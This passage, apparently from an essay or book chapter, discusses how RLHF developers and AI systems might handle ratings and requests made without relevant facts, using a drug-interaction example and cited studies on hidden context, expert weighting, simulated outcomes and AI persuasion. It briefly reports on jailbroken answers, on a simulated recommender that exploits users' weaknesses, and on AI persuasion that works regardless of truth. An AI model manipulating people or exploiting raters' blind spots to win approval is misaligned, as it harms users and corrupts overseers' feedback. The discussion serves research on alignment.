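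A developer can use the same approach when a rater may be missing a fact. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that a rater cares about safety but doesn't know about the interaction, or knows about it and prefers brisk prose. The developer looks at three other comparisons in which the question itself states the danger. A rater who cares about safety would choose the cautious answer in 90% of such cases, and one who prefers brisk prose would choose it in 30%. If this rater chose the cautious answer all three times, the probability of that result is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a rater who cares about safety and 0.3³ = 0.027 for one who prefers brisk prose. The chance that the original choice was due to ignorance therefore rises from 50% to about 96%. But the calculation assumes that the rater's values are the same in every comparison and that no third explanation is possible.

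Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and colleagues made a weaker assumption, only that something missing from the data affects the ratings. They call this "hidden context", and it could be what a rater knows or values, or which instructions the rater received. Hadfield-Menell (2023) presented their work in *Preference Learning in Alignment* and explained that ordinary training combines such raters' ratings using the Borda count, which scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. A slight preference can therefore count as much as a very strong one.

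Suppose the 70 uninformed raters prefer the confident answer by 2 points, and the 30 informed raters prefer the cautious one by 8 because they think the confident answer could kill someone. On average, the raters favour the cautious answer by 1 point. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the uninformed raters choose the confident answer 88% of the time and the informed raters almost never do. The confident answer therefore wins about 62% of the comparisons, which the formula converts to a lead of about 0.48 points. The informed raters' strong preference has little more effect than a moderate one would.

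The researchers propose having the reward model produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters are judging by different standards or from different information. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The range was wider for "jailbroken" answers, which a user gets by exploiting the conflict between an AI's helpfulness and its caution.

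In the drug case, a wide range would give the developer reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't show whether the 30 dissenters knew more or just disliked brisk prose. If none of the 100 raters knew about the interaction, the range would be narrow and the developer would get no warning.

An AI that learns what raters fail to notice can also use that information to mislead them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos and scores a point each time a user watches one to the end. A system with information about both the users' preferences and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, got them to finish about 77% of its videos. One that always chose what the user would most enjoy got them to finish about 46%. But the first system left users worse off than if they had done something else, while the second left them better off. These results depend on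 how the researchers set up the simulation, and ignorance is only one sort of weakness, but they are still a reason to be cautious about building a detailed model of raters' mistakes into a system whose goal is to win approval.

### Unsettled views and differences between groups

Ratings can also vary when the rater isn't missing any facts. Besides the non-attitudes discussed earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues describe "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. One rater gave the same neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have found the reply balanced the first time and evasive the second.

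Wording can also affect people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

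The less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

Raters who are consistent and know all the relevant facts may still disagree because they understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

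*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, compares how different social groups rate AI answers. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The questions were all about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives also rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than the youngest participants did.

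Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the cases, but this figure counts even a one-step difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. Agreement was also low within each group. On toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a developer who knows that a rater is a woman or a conservative can infer little about how that person will rate a particular answer.

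These differences don't show that any group was ignorant. Everyone read the same definitions, and a person can find a remark insulting without knowing anything that others don't. Some people may have learned from experience how such remarks affect their targets, which could count as relevant knowledge. But the study did not test whether sharing that knowledge would change anyone's ratings, and a developer who assumed it would might treat one group's values as mistakes.

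In practice, a developer can make some progress by asking raters again, which exposes some unsettled views, and by telling them the relevant fact, which should change an uninformed choice but not one that reflects different values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because this interpretation of the responses assumes that people generally choose better when they know more. That is much safer than assuming that everyone who disagrees with the developer lacks information.

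### When a rater's ignorance matters

Whether ignorance spoils a rating depends on why the developer wanted it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the "extension" role, they apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the "evidence" role, their ratings help establish some fact. In the "authority" role, they help decide how the AI should behave, much as members of a representative assembly would.

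If a rater doesn't know about the interaction, their choice between the two answers about the drug dose is poor evidence of which answer is safe. It is still good evidence of which answer the public finds reassuring, because most of the public doesn't know about the interaction either. If raters are only extending the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule a choice that gets the facts wrong.

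Ignorance is hardest to deal with when raters have authority, because their ratings then count partly because of who they are, and not only because the ratings are likely to be right. Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their ratings. The freelancers who rate most AI answers seldom meet both conditions. Even a representative panel would have a weak claim to decide whether two medicines interact, though it might have a strong claim to decide how much risk an AI should let people take. Coyne recommends separating such questions and asking each in the way that suits it. When raters simply choose between a confident answer and a cautious one, they answer both questions at once, and the reward model turns both into one score.

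## Inform, correct or defer: how an AI should treat an uninformed preference

Suppose a developer suspects that a rater chose the confident answer about the drug dose only because they didn't know about the interaction. The simplest remedy is to tell the rater about it and ask again. If the rater switches, the developer has their informed preference and doesn't have to guess it.

Hare could accept this remedy, and so could someone who counts preferences as they are, since the rater's second choice is as real as the first. Leaving the choice with the rater also respects their autonomy, unless they have chosen not to know, as Ingrid has. But the developer has to identify the missing fact, find the rater and pay for another answer.

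### Telling people and asking again

Asking again works only if people respond to the fact itself, not merely to being contradicted. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after talking to an AI. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Participants were correct in 61.4% of these sessions beforehand and 60.0% afterwards.

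This small change is the net result of large movements in both directions. Participants who were wrong adopted a correct adviser's answer 74.7% of the time, but participants who were right gave up their answer 50.7% of the time when the adviser was wrong. If a rater switches after hearing about the drug interaction, the switch is therefore only weak evidence that the interaction is real, and the developer has to establish that separately.

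In other sessions, two AI advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The second adviser most helped people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions with two advisers, compared with 22.9% with one. Sceptics also did slightly better with two advisers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

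Opposing arguments may help less if judges respond to how an adviser argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 400 participants, on whether anchoring, jargon, length and unnoticed fallacies sway judges towards the side that uses them. If they do, an adviser defending the confident answer could win by sounding like an expert.

### Evidence without a verdict

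A developer can also help raters before they make their first choice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking AI at Google DeepMind and tested nine ways of showing its work to raters, who judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure.

Raters did best when they saw only the search results and quoted passages that the AI had found. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, they did worse than raters with no help.

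Raters who saw two AI write-ups defending opposite verdicts did no better than unaided raters. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did benefit from opposing arguments, perhaps because they could ask questions over several rounds. The two experiments also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well made those judgements worse.

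For the drug question, these results favour showing the rater the relevant entry from a reference work on drug interactions, without an AI's opinion about which answer is better. Raters then form their own informed preference instead of simply adopting the AI's.

### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

When the developer doesn't know which fact a rater lacks, they can instead show the rater what happens to somebody who follows the advice. Real consequences take time, and it would be wrong to let patients come to harm to collect better ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore had a language model simulate the consequences. In the drug case, the rater might read that the patient took the dose with their other medicine and fell ill before choosing between the answers.

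A confident answer can make raters too optimistic about how the advice will turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes remove the AI's incentive to encourage this optimism, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the user. The AI then can't get a better rating by exaggerating, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

Researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant and had 200 people each use one of them. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant right after the conversation, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

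| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The developer could not have told from immediate satisfaction which assistant was better. However, a language model supplied the preferences used in training, so the study doesn't show how well human raters would do with simulated outcomes. The assistants were also small models, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear-cut question of fact.

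Medicine is less clear-cut. A simulator that doesn't include the interaction will describe a healthy patient. One that does include it can still mislead raters if it shows each of them only one outcome. If the combination harms 1 patient in 50, about 98 raters in 100 will read that the patient who followed the confident answer was fine. Raters would need to see the whole range of outcomes, or just the risk.

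Hindsight suits those who count the preferences people will actually have later, as Heathwood does and Hare did in his requirement of prudence. But people's own hindsight misses mistakes they never discover, such as buying the fake Rembrandt. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, which reveals some of the outcome, from "oracle" hindsight, which reveals all of it. Only oracle hindsight would expose the fake, but a judge who has it knows something the buyer never will. The judge is therefore working out what the buyer would prefer if informed, rather than predicting what the buyer will later prefer.

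### Expert votes and predicted preferences

If the developer can't reach the raters again, they can give more weight to those who know the subject. In the example with 100 raters, the confident answer won 63 votes from the 70 uninformed raters and 3 from the 30 informed ones. If each informed rater counts k times, its share of the vote is:

(63 + 3k)/(70 + 30k)

This falls below one half once k exceeds about 2.33, so the cautious answer wins if an informed rater counts two and a half times as much as an uninformed one.

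Giving some people's preferences more weight than others' violates what voting theorists call anonymity, the rule that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that developers might have reason to drop this rule, for instance because some raters have more experience. They leave open whether democratic norms for voting should apply to training an AI.

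If each rater has a single weight, a developer who gives pharmacists more influence over whether two medicines interact also gives them more influence over how blunt an AI should be. Conitzer and colleagues describe a method that could avoid this. Raters score answers on separate principles, and the system learns each score separately before combining them. A developer could then give pharmacists more weight only on safety.

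An AI can also take the expert's place. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when the AI was confident and used the raters' majority verdict otherwise. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate and the raters' majority 80.6%, but the combination reached 89.3%, and 91.3% when the raters saw the AI's evidence. The combination was more accurate because raters were better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

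A more ambitious approach is to predict what each rater would prefer if informed, and train on that prediction. Conitzer and colleagues propose a model that would predict, from a description of a rater, how that rater would score any answer. They want it to represent different groups fairly, not to correct anyone. But a developer could change the description to say that the rater knows about the interaction, and train on the new prediction instead of the rater's actual choice.

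This would automate Hare's rule. The model would have to learn from raters who did know about the interaction, so its predictions would be right only if informed and uninformed raters otherwise had similar values. The approach is safest when a preference depends on one fact that somebody can check, and much riskier when the developer uses it to predict what people would value. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences.

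### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticised the "preferentist" approach to alignment, reject the assumption that raters are reporting what they want for themselves. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful. If raters are judging by that standard, the rater who picked the confident answer misapplied it, like an examiner who gives full marks to a wrong answer. Correcting the rating doesn't override what the rater wants for themselves.

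One proposal is to align a general-purpose AI with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision but doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it may refuse to harm others.

A good assistant asked about the drug dose would find out what else the patient takes, for the same reason a good pharmacist would. It wouldn't need to estimate how strong anyone's informed preference is. The ideal also gives sensible guidance about Elena, which is to describe the slaughterhouse accurately and let her decide what to make of it.

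Role norms are hard to apply to an AI because people disagree about its role. An AI does the work of both a pharmacist, who should check for interactions before naming a dose, and a librarian, who should help a reader find the page they asked for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide collectively what makes a good assistant, but the people deciding will also be ignorant of some relevant facts. So although role norms reduce the number of preferences that need correcting, someone still has to ask whether the preferences behind the norms are informed.

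### When informing becomes persuading

Most of these remedies rely on giving people information, and an AI that does this can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

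The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

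The AI persuaded mainly by providing information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

Truth made little difference, which is the most important finding for correcting uninformed preferences. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

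The researchers had told the AI to persuade, so an AI asked only to inform might not have the same effect. Still, the experiments show that a change of mind or a feeling of having learned something doesn't prove that a person is better informed.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. But fading isn't a reliable sign of persuasion, because people also forget true and useful facts.

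A better test is to have the AI argue for the opposite side with equal effort. If people reach the same conclusion either way, the facts are probably responsible, but if they agree with whichever side the AI takes, it is persuading them. Rahman and colleagues' single adviser does poorly on this test. It won over 74.7% of its opponents when it was right and 50.7% when it was wrong, so being right added only 24 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the people who started out right may have differed from those who started out wrong.

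A developer can run this test with volunteers but not during a conversation with a patient, where a stricter rule would help. The AI should state the fact on which the preference depends, mention any serious doubt about it, point to a source the person can check, and stop. It can do this for the drug interaction in two or three sentences. The person should then be able to say which fact changed their mind and be ready to change it back if that fact turns out to be false. Someone who had been worn down by 37 claims probably couldn't do the first and wouldn't be ready to do the second.

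### Corrections that remove unwelcome feedback

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse corrections to people's preferences "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". They also ask whether the "true" values behind people's biased answers correspond to anything real, and whether correcting the answers could throw away useful information. For example, a rater may reject the cautious answer partly because they don't know about the interaction and partly because the answer is badly written. Discarding the rating would also discard the evidence that the answer is badly written.

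A developer can abuse the discounting of uninformed preferences even when the people it excludes really are uninformed. Suppose 1,000 people compare an answer that criticises the developer's product with one that praises it, and 550 prefer the criticism. The developer can test their knowledge of the product and drop everyone who fails.

| Who takes the test | Votes for criticism | Votes for praise | Winner |
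|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 550 | 450 | Criticism |
| Only those who preferred criticism (150 fail) | 400 | 450 | Praise |
| Everybody (150 and 130 fail) | 400 | 320 | Criticism |

The developer changed the result by testing only one side. The 150 people did fail the test, so an auditor who checked each exclusion separately would find nothing wrong.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend transparency and accountability in how developers combine feedback. In this example, that could mean choosing the test before seeing the votes, giving it to everybody, keeping the original ratings and publishing the result with and without the exclusions. Giving the 150 people the missing facts and asking them again would be even better. If they still preferred the criticism, the developer could no longer dismiss them as uninformed.

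An AI that judges for itself which requests are uninformed creates a similar risk. It could treat a user's complaint about the AI as a misunderstanding to correct, and the user might have no way to appeal.

### Limits on how an AI may change preferences

*Constructive Alignment* proposes general limits on an AI's influence, which would apply whether or not the AI was correcting a mistake. It treats a person's beliefs and preferences as changing over time, partly because of what the AI does and how its designers present information. The AI would try to improve the person's well-being within these limits:

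- Inner coherence: the AI should not create much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period in question, the person should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the AI should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not get worse. Where there is reliable evidence, the AI may help to reduce them. This applies only to facts, not to moral disagreements.
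- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence compares the preferences a person would have with this AI to those they would have under some baseline, such as being left alone or talking to a human tutor. At every step, the difference has to stay below a maximum, written δ:

distance(preferences with the AI, preferences under the baseline) < δ

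What the rule forbids depends on the baseline. Suppose a patient's preference for the confident answer has strength +6 and would fall to −8 if he knew about the interaction, and suppose δ is 5. If the baseline is being left alone, telling him the truth would shift his preference by 14 points, so the rule forbids it. If the baseline is a conversation with a competent pharmacist, he would end up at −8 anyway. Telling him the truth then leaves him at the baseline, while keeping quiet leaves him 14 points away from it and breaks the rule.

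The pharmacist is clearly the better baseline here, but we know this only because we already think the patient should hear about the interaction. The rule on factual errors doesn't settle the matter, because an AI that said nothing would satisfy the rule by making the patient's mistake no worse.

The proposal also judges reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, which the AI may have helped to form. Viktor might endorse having joined the sect once it had changed his views. The limit on influence would partly protect against this, which is a good reason to combine the constraints instead of relying on one.

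*Constructive Alignment* presents its five constraints as one possible set and leaves open how to measure distance, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. The constraints also come from the researchers, not from the people whose preferences are at stake. Under higher-order idealisation, a person who wanted an AI to challenge their views as hard as possible could ask for a higher limit.

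### What developers tell their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond a literal request to the person's deeper aims and long-term well-being, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

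Anthropic considers it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may be happy never to learn how to write it. Claude's constitution describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and tells Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reason. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong.

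OpenAI gave similar instructions in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If the direction of a conversation seems to conflict with a user's longer-term goals, the model should briefly point this out, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. On medical questions, it should provide information and, where appropriate, suggest seeing a professional.

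Both companies therefore favour informing people and then usually deferring to them, which is close to Mill's view of the man at the bridge. The model must still judge when somebody has understood a warning, which is difficult in a text conversation. Endorsement on reflection also has the weakness seen in Elena's case, since people may endorse different things depending on how they reflect. These rules are for a finished model talking to a user, and they don't settle how much weight to give a rater's mistaken choice during training.

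### The rater and the user

The rater's choice about the drug dose will help train a model that many people use. Suppose 10,000 people ask it the same question, and 200 of them take the other medicine. If the model learns to give the confident answer, those 200 people will be at risk because of something the rater didn't know.

The developer should therefore correct the rating. If possible, they should show the rater the evidence about the interaction and ask again. Otherwise, they should rely on pharmacists to judge safety and use the rater's original choice only as evidence of which answer is easier to read. The rater loses very little, because the answer was never for their own use. A developer who keeps the original rating can restore it if the correction turns out to be wrong.

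Suppose the rater learns about the interaction and still prefers the confident answer, because they think people should get a straight reply. The preference is now informed, but it still shouldn't determine what the model tells patients. The 200 people don't know about the risk, so they can't have accepted it, and the rater can't accept it for them. If the rater is on a representative panel deciding how much risk an AI should let people take, their preference counts as one vote.

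Suppose a man asks the finished model for a dose that he will take himself, and wants a single figure with no warnings. The AI can ask him what else he takes, which a developer looking through old ratings often can't do. If he names the other medicine, the AI should tell him about the interaction and where he can check it. His wish for a bare figure probably depends on thinking that the figure is safe, and most people would change their minds once they knew about the interaction.

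He might say he doesn't want to hear about any risks. Ingrid knew what the genetic test was for when she declined it, but this man may have only the usual list of minor side effects in mind. Before taking his refusal as final, the AI can tell him that this combination has a serious problem.

If he understands the danger and still wants the figure, the AI has a much stronger reason to defer to him than to the rater, because he will bear the risk. He may also know something the AI doesn't, for example that his doctor prescribed both medicines and is monitoring him. If the AI overrules him by mistake, he may go without a treatment he needs.

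The AI can sometimes defer to his decision without helping him carry it out. If it has good reason to think the dose would kill him, it may decline to give the figure, as a pharmacist may decline to hand over a medicine. It should tell him that it is declining and why. It shouldn't give him a false figure or pretend not to know, because it would then control his decision by deceiving him, like the lying doctor in Taylor's example.

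The AI also has less reason to defer if he is too ill or distressed to take in the warning, or if the medicine is for somebody else. A man asking about his mother's tablets is in much the same position as the rater, because someone else will bear the consequences of his choice. The AI should then be slower to accept his word that the risk is worth taking.

One person can be both user and rater. Suppose the man gets his figure with the warning, then clicks a button to say he would have preferred the figure alone. In the conversation, the AI can respect that preference and stop repeating the warning. But if the developer later uses the click as training data, it will influence what the model tells other people, most of whom won't have read the warning. The developer should therefore ignore the click when deciding whether the warning is needed.
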